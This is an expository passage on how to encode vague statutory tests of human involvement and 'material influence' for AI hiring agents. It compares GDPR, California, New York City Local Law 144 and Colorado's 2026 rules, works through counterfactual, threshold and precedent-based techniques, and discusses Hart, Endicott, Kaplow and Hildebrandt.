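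The word "substantially" adds almost nothing once the three conditions are in place. There is no percentage to estimate:

```
covered(d)         ←  significant(d) ∧ uses_output(d) ∧ ¬human_involved(d)
human_involved(d)  ←  ∃h (can_interpret(h) ∧ analysed(h, d) ∧ can_change(h, d))
```

Here d is the decision and h is a person. The second line requires one person to meet all three conditions. If the code checked only that someone met each condition, a company could pass with a well-trained assistant who reads the files but can't overrule the agent, and a manager who can overrule it but doesn't read the files.

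Two of the conditions are fairly stable, so a company can store a training record and a permission for each recruiter and look them up when needed. Whether the recruiter analysed the application has to be checked for every decision, and a log gives only indirect evidence of it. If a recruiter approved 570 rejections in twenty minutes, she spent about two seconds on each and cannot have analysed them. If she took two minutes over each, she may have read the applications carefully or been doing something else, so the timing alone can't confirm that she reviewed them.

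The test also gives the company a good deal of control over whether the law applies. It can take its ranking agent out of the rules on automated decisions by hiring and training enough recruiters and letting them decide. The regulator may have wanted this, since a person then reads the applications. But the rules don't protect an applicant whose recruiter reads everything and still gives great weight to the agent's rank.

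### The criterion with the most weight

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use a covered hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. A rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

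The second situation is as close as any of these laws comes to a numerical test. The law covers the tool if the score counts for 40 per cent and two interviews count for 30 per cent each, but not if all three count equally.

Whether the tool's score is the weightiest criterion can depend on how the employer lists the other criteria. If the score is worth 40 per cent and "the interview" is worth 60, the score is not the weightiest criterion, so the tool is outside the definition. If the employer instead lists communication, experience and motivation at 20 per cent each, all assessed in that same interview, the score becomes the weightiest criterion, although every applicant gets the same total as before.

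Weight is also a poor measure of influence when one set of marks varies more than another. Suppose the tool's score makes up 30 per cent of an applicant's total and the interview makes up the rest. If the tool's scores range from 20 to 90, while cautious interviewers give everyone between 70 and 75, the score can move the total by 21 points and the interview by only 3.5. The tool's score therefore mostly determines the ranking. An employer could detect this by comparing the spread of the marks, but the rule does not require it to.

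Many recruiters don't use numerical weights. A recruiter might see a rank of 47, read the CV and decide not to interview the applicant. The employer would have to work out afterwards which criterion mattered most to her, and she may not know.

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded to the law. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

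An overly narrow definition is only one possible explanation for there being just 18 reports. Some employers may not use such tools, or may give them less weight than the threshold requires. Others may have wrongly decided that the definition does not cover them, or may be ignoring the law. An employer with an embarrassing audit result might also prefer to risk a fine rather than publish it. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and need not explain a decision that it doesn't, so Wright and colleagues could not infer from a missing report that an employer had broken the law. They called this situation "null compliance".

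Weak enforcement probably accounts for some of the silence. In an audit of the law's enforcement published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same 32 companies that the city's department had reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The department had also received only two complaints about such tools in roughly two years.

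How much of it comes from the definition is unknown. To find out, somebody would need to see which tools a sample of employers use and how much weight they give each output. Rejected applicants can't supply this information because they can't tell whether the score counted for 30 per cent or 50. The city's rule is more precise than most influence tests, but it depends on a fact that is in the employer's own files, and only an inspector could check it.

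### Colorado's change of test

Colorado's 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Its central duty was to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*. A substantial factor had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, so even a small influence could qualify.

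Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, the replacement for the state's AI Act, on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), the new law dropped requirements including the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Under the new test, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is a non-*de minimis* factor (one large enough to matter) in making the decision and affects the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly excluded "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

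Mondaq describes this as a higher bar than the old one. It is also harder to check in advance, because whether a ranking *affected* a particular rejection depends on what the recruiter did with it. Under the old bar, someone could check before the first application arrived whether the ranking was *capable* of altering rejections, since that depends on how the company has organised its recruitment.

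The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out two interpretations in full. On 11 August 2026 the state attorney general's office asked the public which one it should adopt.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A *de minimis* factor | Has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact | Is not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may drop out if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
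| Evidence that the output did not influence the decision | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing it, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a grade average | A competent decision-maker with the authority to decide analysed substantial other information, and the outcome fits that information |

Suppose a recruiter bases a fifth of her decision on the agent's score and the rest on her own interview. The score counts under Standard 1 because a fifth is not trivial, but it probably doesn't count under Standard 2 because the interview played a much larger role.

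Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of *de minimis*. The structure of the statute gives some support to Standard 2, because a separate clause already excludes trivial and incidental uses and would add little if *de minimis* meant only "trivial". But legislatures do repeat themselves, so this argument is weaker than it would be for a more concise statute. Standard 2 also reuses the phrase "substantial factor" from the repealed act with a narrower meaning, which makes the term harder to search for in databases.

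The notice also included a question about who should owe the duties when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on its output. A constraint has to specify who is responsible, because otherwise each company may assume that the other has sent the required notice.

### The presumption and the fight over it

Both standards came with the same presumption, which matters more to a programmer than the definitions do. Written as a rule, with o for the output and d for the decision, it looks roughly like this:

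```
presumed(o, d)  ←  limits_or_evaluates(o)
                   ∧ about(o, person(d))
                   ∧ (seen_before(o, d) ∨ screened_data(o, d))
                   ∧ consistent(o, d)
```

The first predicate is true if the output narrows the options, sets a threshold or produces something like a rank, score or recommendation. The third line is true if the decision-maker saw the output before or while deciding, or if the company used it to filter what she saw. A log can record nearly all of this. The presumption therefore depends on what appeared on screen and when, rather than on what the recruiter was thinking, and the employer must rebut it if it is misleading.

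The last predicate is harder to apply to ranks than to recommendations. A recommendation to reject an applicant is consistent with rejecting her. But if she ranks 12th out of 300 for a single post, her rank looks favourable even though she will normally be rejected. The company has to decide whether that rejection agrees with her rank or contradicts it.

Businesses mostly wanted a higher threshold. The technology trade group CCIA had already complained in July, in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), that "non-de minimis factor" was a much lower bar than California's. In September, Crenshaw's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to Standard 1. The securities industry's association, SIFMA, preferred a strengthened Standard 2 in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence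 Service* (2026). Under that version, selecting a case for human review would not count as material influence. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups instead pressed for stronger rules.

An interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes this standard as closer to California's regulations, except for the presumption. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the draft also expanded the relevant evidence to include whether staff have written internal instructions to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the software uses data that a person could not reasonably review. An employer that needs an AI system because there is too much data for anyone to read would have trouble showing that its staff reached the same conclusion alone.

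The draft's examples were strict on employers. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes one in which a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even if the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files. It also applies to a tool that ranks applicants from "strongest" to "weakest" without giving a number. When a staffing agency is involved, the draft left the duties with the employer that makes the decision, though that employer may contract for help.

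Crenshaw returned to the presumption in October, objecting in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that it confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion for independent reasons. A small calculation supports him. Suppose the tool and the recruiter each judge 90 per cent of applicants correctly and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right (81 per cent) or both are wrong (1 per cent). If the recruiter sees the score but ignores it, the presumption still applies to 82 per cent of her decisions, and a more accurate tool would raise that share.

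This objection is strong against treating agreement as proof of influence, but weaker against treating it as a reason to ask for evidence. The employer knows what the recruiter read and when, while the applicant doesn't and could rarely prove influence if the burden of proof were hers. Crenshaw proposed dropping the trigger and instead using the draft's other factors as the test, including independent review and the authority to reject the output. That would track causation better, but each decision would then need an assessment of quality that a program can't make.

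Much of the discussion at the 26 October hearing was about the same dispute. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers wanted the test to depend on reliance, while others defended the presumption. Several asked what evidence would be enough to show that a human had decided independently.

The adopted rules kept the presumption. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) says they were adopted on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes Rule 6.2 as covering a rank, score, classification or recommendation that is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence about the person who decided, such as what else they looked at, how much time they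 had and whether they could disagree.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives an example close to the recruiting agent. An employer ranks several hundred applicants, and a manager reviews the ranking and mainly interviews those at the top. The ranking may have materially influenced the outcome even though a human chose whom to hire. The law firm adds that using an output to filter or organise what the decision-maker considers can be enough.

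Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that human review gives no automatic exemption. It suggests that a tool's output will usually be more than a negligible factor, because the company would otherwise have no reason to use it. The conclusion is right, but the reasoning is too broad, because a tool can be useful even if it leaves most decisions unchanged. For example, a company might rank applications only after a recruiter has decided, to catch any she misread.

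Enforcement may start after the law takes effect. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the AI company xAI is challenging the statute and has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask a federal court to block it. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the statute until 14 days after the court rules on such a motion.

### One ranking under four tests

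The following table applies the four tests to different uses of the same ranking, without considering where the applicant lives. In each case, the recruiter is assumed to understand the ranking and is allowed to overrule it.

| What the recruiter does | GDPR | California | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the agent rejects everyone below rank thirty | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
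| Approves the rejections without opening the applications | Covered, since her part is only symbolic | Covered | Covered | Presumed covered |
| Reads every application and gives the rank 40 per cent of the weight and two other criteria 30 per cent each | Probably not | Not covered | Covered | Presumed covered if her decision matches the rank |
| Does the same with three equal weights | Probably not | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed covered if her decision matches the rank |
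| Records her decision before she sees the rank, and keeps to it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* supports the fourth row. Its model disclosure to a rejected applicant mentions an automated score with the same weight as the interviewers' scores. The employer owes that disclosure only if the score materially influenced the decision, so equal weight counts as material influence in this example.

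The tests give the same result in the first two rows and the last. If a company's agent works only in the ways those rows describe, the company can encode its influence test without deciding what "substantially" or "materially" means. It does have to decide for the middle rows, where a person makes a real decision after seeing the machine's output.

### A different output, a different decision

For these cases, a programmer might try a counterfactual test, in which an output influences a decision if a different output would have changed it. The Court of Justice has accepted similar reasoning for explaining automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different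 result. The court was considering changes to the data used to calculate the score, whereas an influence test concerns how people use the score.

Suppose ten people apply for the warehouse post. The recruiter invites everyone who scores at least 75 and has a forklift licence, which she checks herself.

| Applicant | Score | Licence | Result | Would any other score change it? | Would a change of up to 5 points? |
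|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | Yes | Invited | Yes | No |
| B | 88 | No | Rejected | No | No |
| C | 84 | Yes | Invited | Yes | No |
| D | 79 | Yes | Invited | Yes | Yes |
| E | 78 | Yes | Invited | Yes | Yes |
| F | 71 | Yes | Rejected | Yes | Yes |
| G | 66 | Yes | Rejected | Yes | No |
| H | 60 | No | Rejected | No | No |
| I | 52 | Yes | Rejected | Yes | No |
| J | 40 | Yes | Rejected | Yes | No |

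If the test allows comparison with any other score, the output influenced eight of the ten decisions. The exceptions are B and H, who had no licence and would have failed whatever score the agent gave them. This fits Colorado's August draft, in which a documented and consistently applied cut-off could rebut the presumption.

If the test allows only a five-point change, it finds influence for D, E and F alone. It wrongly excludes G, who has a licence and lost her interview because of her score of 66, just because that score was too low for five points to change the result. The narrow version measures whose result could change if the tool makes a small error. A company would do well to have somebody recheck D, E and F, but it should not use this version to decide whom the law covers.

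The wide version works well here because the recruiter follows a fixed rule, but it becomes too broad when she uses judgement. A recruiter who normally pays little attention to scores might still look again at a candidate who scored zero. In nearly every case, some possible score would then have changed her decision, and the test would find influence wherever she had looked at a score. It would come close to Colorado's old "capable of altering" wording.

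A fixed number of places causes another problem. If the recruiter invites the five highest-scoring applicants with a licence, A, C, D, E and F get interviews and G narrowly misses one. If G's score rises from 66 to 72, F loses her place although her own score is still 71. A test that varies only F's score would miss this, so the program has to vary everybody's scores. With 600 applicants, there are far too many combinations to try one by one, but a simple rule such as "the top five" makes most of them unnecessary to check.

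### Where the counterfactual test fails

The most obvious alternative is no output, which means asking what the recruiter would have done without the agent. Suppose she would have read F's application and rejected F because of a poor reference. With the agent, she saw F's score of 71 and never opened the application. F is rejected either way, so by this test the score had no influence, even though it was the only reason anyone had for rejecting F.

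Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, where one cause acts before another that would have produced the same effect. A recruiter who reads the whole file, sees the score and rejects F because of the reference reaches the same outcome as one who never opens the file. Crenshaw's objection is persuasive for the first recruiter but much less so for the second. A test that compares only final results can't distinguish them, because they differ in how they reached the decision. California's requirement that the reviewer analyse the other information does this better.

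Anchoring is harder to detect because the person it affects may not notice it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65, though they had no reason to think the number was relevant. A recruiter has some reason to trust a score of 79, so it may well influence her judgement at least as much. She could read the entire application, honestly report that she had made up her own mind, and still have given D a better mark than she would have without seeing the score.

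In principle the counterfactual test covers anchoring, since a lower score would have produced a lower mark. In practice this can't be checked, because the recruiter can't forget the score and read the application again for the first time. And if D would have been invited even with the lower mark, then under this test the score did not influence the invitation, even though the higher mark may carry over into the final round.

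The order of a list can influence a decision even when no score is visible. Suppose the agent sorts 300 applications from best to worst and removes the scores. A recruiter who reads carefully until lunch and quickly afterwards gives the first hundred a better chance, yet she would be logged as never having opened a ranking. A programmer who defined `seen_before` as "the score appeared on her screen" would miss this influence, because the agent's output here is the order of the list.

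A company can measure some of these effects by experiment. It could take a random 100 of the 600 applications, shuffle them and hide their ranks. Suppose the recruiter invites 5 per cent of low-ranked applicants when she can see the rank and 12 per cent when she can't. The ranking would then appear to lower their chances by seven percentage points. But only about 90 applications in the hidden group would be low-ranked, so the margin of error would also be about seven points, and the company would need several rounds of hiring before it could rely on the result. Even then, the result would be an average. It could show that the ranking keeps some people from getting an interview, but not whether it kept applicant 212 from getting one, which is what Colorado's law depends on.

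To test whether the rank influenced the decision on a single applicant, the agent could withhold it until the recruiter has read the application and recorded her decision. It could then show her the rank and let her reconsider. The log would hold her decisions with and without the rank, and a program could compare them. Any change would be strong evidence of influence. However, somebody would have to read all 600 applications first, which is the work the company bought the agent to avoid.

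## Why vague terms persist and how formal rules can handle them

Colorado's attorney general spent more than three months of 2026 turning the words "materially influence" into rules, and employers will still need judgement to show that a recruiter decided independently. The usual explanation for why the legislature didn't set a numeric threshold combines three claims: nobody can remove vagueness from law, legislatures leave it there on purpose so that someone else can judge, and precise thresholds encourage people to avoid them. These claims need separate tests because they have different consequences for an encoded rule.

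### Removing vagueness

In Hart's example of a park that bans vehicles, a car is in the core of the word "vehicle", where it clearly applies, and a bicycle is in its penumbra, where its application is uncertain. In Caputo's summary of Hart's view, an official has discretion in the penumbra and can consider the purpose of the rule. If the town council was worried about fast traffic, the official has a reason to ban bicycles but not tricycles. Adding definitions doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the words in a definition have penumbras too.

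Even the core of a term's meaning is less safe to encode than it looks. In a well-known objection to Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park, a town wants to mount a military truck there as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the council was presumably not thinking of monuments. Timothy Endicott, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law and language, notes that even a clear case counts as a "vehicle" because the purposes of the rule clearly support using the word. A program that stores `vehicle(truck)` records the classification without the purposes that justify it.

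Endicott illustrates vagueness with bald tyres. Suppose that driving on them counts as careless. A new tyre is not bald, and removing one molecule of rubber can't make a tyre bald if it wasn't already. Repeating that step leads to the false conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald. Philosophers call this the *sorites paradox*. Some think there is a sharp boundary that nobody knows, while others think borderline cases have no right answer. The difference hardly matters to a programmer, because neither theory gives a tread depth to use in a rule.

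But a legislature can supply one. Endicott points out that lawmakers usually set a speed limit instead of using expressions like "very fast". The UK Parliament fixed value added tax at 20 per cent, and tax collectors have no discretion to charge 18 per cent. So the claim that "nobody can remove vagueness" is often false for single terms.

The claim that law needs vague terms is much more plausible for a whole legal system than for a single rule. A minimum tyre tread depth, for example, does not cover a driver who steers with her knees. Traffic law also needs a rule against careless driving because careless behaviour is too varied for any one measurement to capture.

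A precise offence can also have exceptions that its text does not mention. Endicott (2021), in *Notes to Law and Language*, imagines a legal system whose general criminal law includes a defence of necessity. When the legislature creates a new offence, the defence applies even though the legislature did not mention it. A programmer could encode every word of the new offence correctly and still get the wrong result for someone who broke the law to save a life.

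### Leaving the judgement to someone else

Some vague terms, such as "reasonable care" and "due process", require the people who apply the law to work out what care or process somebody is owed, so their vagueness is not a failed attempt at precision. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin concluded that such abstract words are not vague, at least not in the way "heap" is. Endicott disagrees because the tyre argument also works for "careless". A theory of careful driving would be a poor one if a single molecule of tyre rubber could make a driver careless.

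Kaplow's comparison of costs gives legislatures a reason to delegate, because they pay for drafting a rule only once, while the cost of interpreting a standard recurs with every case. If R is the extra cost of the rule, s the extra cost of applying the standard to one case and n the number of cases, the rule is cheaper when:

```
n × s > R
```

Suppose a precise test of influence would cost €500,000 to develop, while a vague one would add €5,000 to the cost of each dispute. The precise test would pay for itself after 100 disputes. If the legislature expects only ten, it does better to use the vague term "materially" and let courts resolve those disputes.

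When deciding whether to define a term precisely, a legislature may count only the disputes that reach a lawyer, but an AI agent that has to apply the term needs an answer every time it acts, which could be thousands of times a week. A company can therefore have good reason to write a precise rule for its own agent even if the legislature was right to leave the term vague.

Deciding whether a legislature left a term vague on purpose requires evidence. Colorado's law leaves "materially influence" fairly open and lets the attorney general make rules, which looks like deliberate delegation. The vagueness of "search" in the law's exceptions looks more like an oversight, since nothing in the text suggests that anyone wanted a court to decide whether the word covers a recruiting agent's search for candidates.

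When a legislature deliberately leaves a term vague, it delegates the interpretation to courts and regulators, not to the employer's programmer. The employer still has to act before any court has ruled, so it needs its own interpretation. It should treat that interpretation as provisional and store it separately from the statute's wording, so that programmers can replace it after a later ruling without rewriting the whole program.

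Delegation also has a drawback that Kaplow's comparison of drafting and interpretation leaves out. If the law did not settle a case when the employer acted, a judge can later hold the employer liable even if it adopted a sensible reading of the law and encoded it faithfully. Endicott reports that some see this as contrary to the rule of law, because it makes the law retroactive.

### Thresholds and avoidance

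*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People change their behaviour when they know what someone is measuring. Li makes a similar argument about spam filters and fraud detection, where opponents study each new defence and look for a way round it.

An obvious way for employers to avoid New York City's hiring law is to list several interview criteria as one, so that the software's score no longer carries the most weight. But nobody knows how many employers have done this.

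Vague terms also allow avoidance, because an employer can adopt the reading that suits it, and this is harder to detect. An inspector who sees the list of criteria can add up the weights and ask why the interview appears as one item, but an employer that privately decided its ranking was not "material" may have no document to inspect.

Lawmakers also want some kinds of avoidance. A driver who does 54 in a 55 mph zone is doing what the law intends, and so is an employer that reduces the weight it puts on its software and gives recruiters time to read the applications. A threshold works badly when someone can satisfy it without changing anything that matters, as in the relisted interview. New York's speed law addresses this by combining its numerical limit with a vague standard that also applies below the limit.

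### Hildebrandt's objection

Hildebrandt, a legal scholar and philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objects more broadly to turning law into code. Ordinarily a legislature enacts a text, officials apply it, and a court ultimately decides what it means. She argues that code merges these stages. A program's terms must have a definite scope, so somebody has to choose one interpretation before the program runs, and the program then applies it to everyone.

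In her phrase, this "freezes the future", because the program can't adapt to circumstances its writer did not foresee. It also "scales the past", because the choices are based on earlier cases. Programmers can add an exception for each new circumstance, but the decision tree grows and still lags behind events. A term like "reasonable" needs no such update, because a court can apply it to things that did not exist when the legislature used it.

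Hildebrandt values this flexibility mainly because it lets someone who disagrees with an official's reading of a text propose another and ask an independent court to choose. If software has already fixed the reading, she expects more people to go to court, which would make the software less efficient. Legislatures might then restrict the right to challenge the software, and arbitrary rules could continue without court review.

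How much this matters for an agent's constraint depends on what the code replaces. COHUBICOL, the research project that Hildebrandt led, places systems for writing rules as code on a spectrum by their effect on law. Software that refuses a benefit claim by itself, with no practical way to appeal, is the kind of system she fears. A check that holds back an employer's rejection email does not change the statute, and a court that hears the applicant's case will read the statute, not the employer's code.

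The objection is weaker still when such a check wrongly blocks an email, since the usual result is a delay. It is stronger when the check wrongly lets an email through, because the applicant may never learn that the law gave her a right to human review, and so she won't go to court. If a thousand employers buy the same compliance software, one vendor's reading of "materially influence" could govern hundreds of thousands of applications before a judge interprets the phrase.

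Hildebrandt's point about who fixes an interpretation, and when, does not depend on a prediction that code will replace law. *Is code destined to supersede law?* groups her with Roger Brownsword and William Lucy, who build on her arguments. Brownsword goes further and considers a future in which technology might be a "game-ender" for law.

She also sees a role for software in legal settings and proposes "legal protection by design", which means building safeguards into a system instead of trying to automate compliance. People should be able to appeal an automated decision and get both a meaningful explanation of its logic and a legal justification for it. "Your score was 71 and the cutoff was 75" explains applicant 212's rejection but doesn't justify it legally, because it doesn't show that the employer was entitled to use that score.

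### Stipulating a number

The most direct way to encode a vague term is to choose a number. Road traffic has a well-developed example. Drivers have to keep a safe distance from the car in front, and a self-driving car needs to know how many metres that is. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which calculates the minimum distance d as follows:

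```
d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))
```

The formula gives the gap d that the rear car needs to avoid hitting the front car if the front car suddenly brakes. The front car, travelling at speed w, brakes at rate B and stops after w²/(2B) metres. The rear car is travelling at speed v and takes ρ seconds to react. In the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time, so it covers vρ + aρ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at rate b and needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) metres to stop. The required gap is the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's. If the result is negative, the rear car needs no gap, and the `max` sets d to zero.

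Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a is 2 m/s². The other three values then make a large difference.

| Reaction time ρ | Rear car's braking b | Front car's braking B | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |

Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 40 metres at this speed. That distance is comfortably safe in the second row but more than 16 metres too short in the first. The rows use the same physics and differ only in how hard the rear car has to brake, which is a judgement about what road users may expect of each other. Much of the legal meaning of "safe" therefore depends on the value chosen for b.

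This is still a real gain, because engineers who might talk past each other about "safe" can settle more of a disagreement about b by testing brakes, looking at accident data and working out how each extra metre per second squared would affect traffic. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. The formula is far more detailed than a 55 mph limit, but both specify in advance what a driver must do.

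A hiring rule has no equivalent of the physics, so a company would have to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. It could decide, for example, that a label materially influences hiring if it changes an applicant's chance of an interview by more than five percentage points. But the company might be unable to apply that rule. In the earlier example of an experiment with hidden ranks, the margin of error was about seven points, so a single round of hiring could not reliably detect a five-point effect.

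The company has an advantage over a legislature because it can usually be stricter than the law. It doesn't need to find the exact boundary of "material" as long as its own number is safely on the stricter side, just as a car that keeps a distance of 56.5 metres also satisfies anyone who thinks 36.3 is enough. A stricter number leads to unnecessary checks, and it may still turn out to be on the wrong side in a situation nobody considered, such as an icy road, where both b and B fall.

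### Asking a person

The other techniques don't use a number. To compare them, suppose that the company wants its agent to sort applications into "useful" and "less useful", and that the law covers any step that "materially influences" who gets the job, with no further guidance. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, visa software that relies on the filter can't give documents these two labels. It is less clear whether the imaginary law covers the agent's sorting, because that may depend on what the recruiter does with the two piles.

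The simplest technique is to leave the vague predicate undefined and have a person decide whether it applies. The program evaluates everything else, such as whether the decision concerns employment, and stops when it reaches `materially_influences`. A 1980s program that encoded the British Nationality Act handled "good character" this way.

Some programming languages can show when a person needs to step in. According to *Closing the Loop*, Catala, a language for encoding statutes alongside their text, returns a conflict error if two exceptions apply at once and a different error if no rule covers the case. These errors expose contradictions and gaps, but not vagueness. If someone has entered "no" for `materially_influences`, the program runs without an error and gives a definite answer, even if that "no" was doubtful. The programmer therefore has to mark vague predicates manually.

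She also has to decide how often to ask. Asking the recruiter about each of 600 applications would be tedious and mostly pointless, since the answer depends much more on how the company uses the labels than on who applied. It makes more sense to ask a lawyer once about the whole arrangement, and again if it changes. The lawyer might answer that the labels are material if the recruiter skips the "less useful" pile, and immaterial if the recruiter sees them only after deciding. The program can check these conditions, so it doesn't need to ask about each application.

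Li gives a more principled reason for involving people, arguing that some practical knowledge is lost when written down as rules. His paper includes no measurements to support this. The claim seems too strong for this example, since the lawyer's two conditions are easy to write down. It fits better when the recruiter has to judge whether an unusual career makes someone a good payroll clerk.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* notes that a judge has to deliver a judgment even when the law has a gap, and can't simply declare the matter unclear. A company's AI agent can declare a matter unclear and pass the question to a lawyer. This gives the lawyer more work and makes the applicant wait for an answer, which may take a week. If the lawyer answers similar questions differently in March and in June, the agent will follow both answers.

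### Deciding from earlier cases

Courts reduce that inconsistency by following precedents, and a program can do something similar. The philosopher John Horty, developing a proposal by Grant Lamond, models a precedent as a ranking of reasons. *Closing the Loop* explains the model with the rule on vehicles in the park. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so a later court must also treat a motorised scooter with the same two features as a vehicle.

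A child's tricycle is recreational and slow, so the court has no reason to exclude it and must let it in. An ambulance involves an emergency, a reason the earlier court never weighed. The precedent doesn't settle that case, so the court may decide either way, and its decision adds a new ranking of reasons for future cases.

The company could build such a record from its lawyer's decisions. Suppose she has decided two cases.

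| Case | Reasons to call it consequential | Reasons against | Decision | Her reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking payroll applicants | It judges merit and changes the reading order | The recruiter reads every application | Consequential | It judges merit |
| Sorting applications by post | It changes the reading order | The recruiter reads every application, and the applicant chose the post | Not consequential | The applicant chose the post |

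Each decision ranks the lawyer's reason above all the reasons on the losing side:

```
{judges_merit}     >  {reads_all}
{applicant_chose}  >  {changes_order}
```

Now the company proposes the "useful" and "less useful" labels. They judge merit and change the reading order, but the recruiter will still read every application. To classify the labels as inconsequential, the program would have to rank `reads_all` above `judges_merit` and `changes_order` together. But `judges_merit` already outranks `reads_all` on its own, and adding another reason on the same side can't weaken that side. The program must therefore classify the labels as consequential, and it can cite the case that led to this result.

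Suppose instead that the recruiter set the test herself, and the agent labels an application "less useful" only if it contains no forklift licence. This adds a reason against, `recruiter_set_test`, that the lawyer has never weighed. Either answer is consistent with the lawyer's earlier decisions, so the program should send her the question and record her answer as a third case.

The model needs the lawyer's reasons as well as her decision. This is a demanding requirement because people often agree on a result but not on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Caputo discusses alongside Hart's, considers this a strength of legal reasoning. Through what he calls "incompletely theorized agreements", people with different values can accept the same decision without settling their deeper disagreement.

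Suppose a second lawyer agrees that the ranking was consequential, but because it changed the reading order. The program would then store `changes_order` as the winning reason, which would give the company a different rule. If the agent later labels applications without changing their order, the program must still answer "consequential" under the first lawyer's reason, but the question is open under the second lawyer's.

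The technique also depends on how people describe each case. Somebody has to decide whether a label "judges merit", which is itself a vague phrase. The ordering is rigorous after that, but a lawyer who describes the forklift label as "recording a fact" instead will get a different result from the same two precedents.

*Closing the Loop* argues that the penumbra shrinks as courts decide more cases and settle open questions. Its example is the American question of whether an activity is "economic in nature", which affects how far Congress can regulate it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), lower courts no longer have to work out whether growing marijuana for personal medical use is economic. The argument seems right for this class of facts, but one of the paper's footnotes shows that the process can reverse. A court of appeals decided that a dredge was not a "vessel"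 because an earlier court had classified a similar platform the same way. The Supreme Court then held in *Stewart v. Dutra* that the dredge was a vessel. A program that had stored the earlier classification would have been right for years until that ruling made it wrong.

Companies also have few court cases to learn from under new laws such as Colorado's. Until courts have ruled, a company could use official examples, although regulators don't always state which feature of an example was decisive. It could also have a language model generate variations of those examples for its lawyer to decide. Caputo suggests a similar method for teaching AI systems what a principle means, in which people judge generated examples. He warns that models may mostly produce examples near the core of a word's meaning, when a company would learn most from the doubtful ones.

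Precedents also carry different weight in different countries. In Italy, earlier judgments can guide a judge but do not become part of the criminal code. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for Italian criminal law that learns rules from past verdicts and tags each one so the user can see whether a result comes from the code or only from earlier judgments. A company could tag its lawyer's decisions in the same way.

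### Keeping several readings

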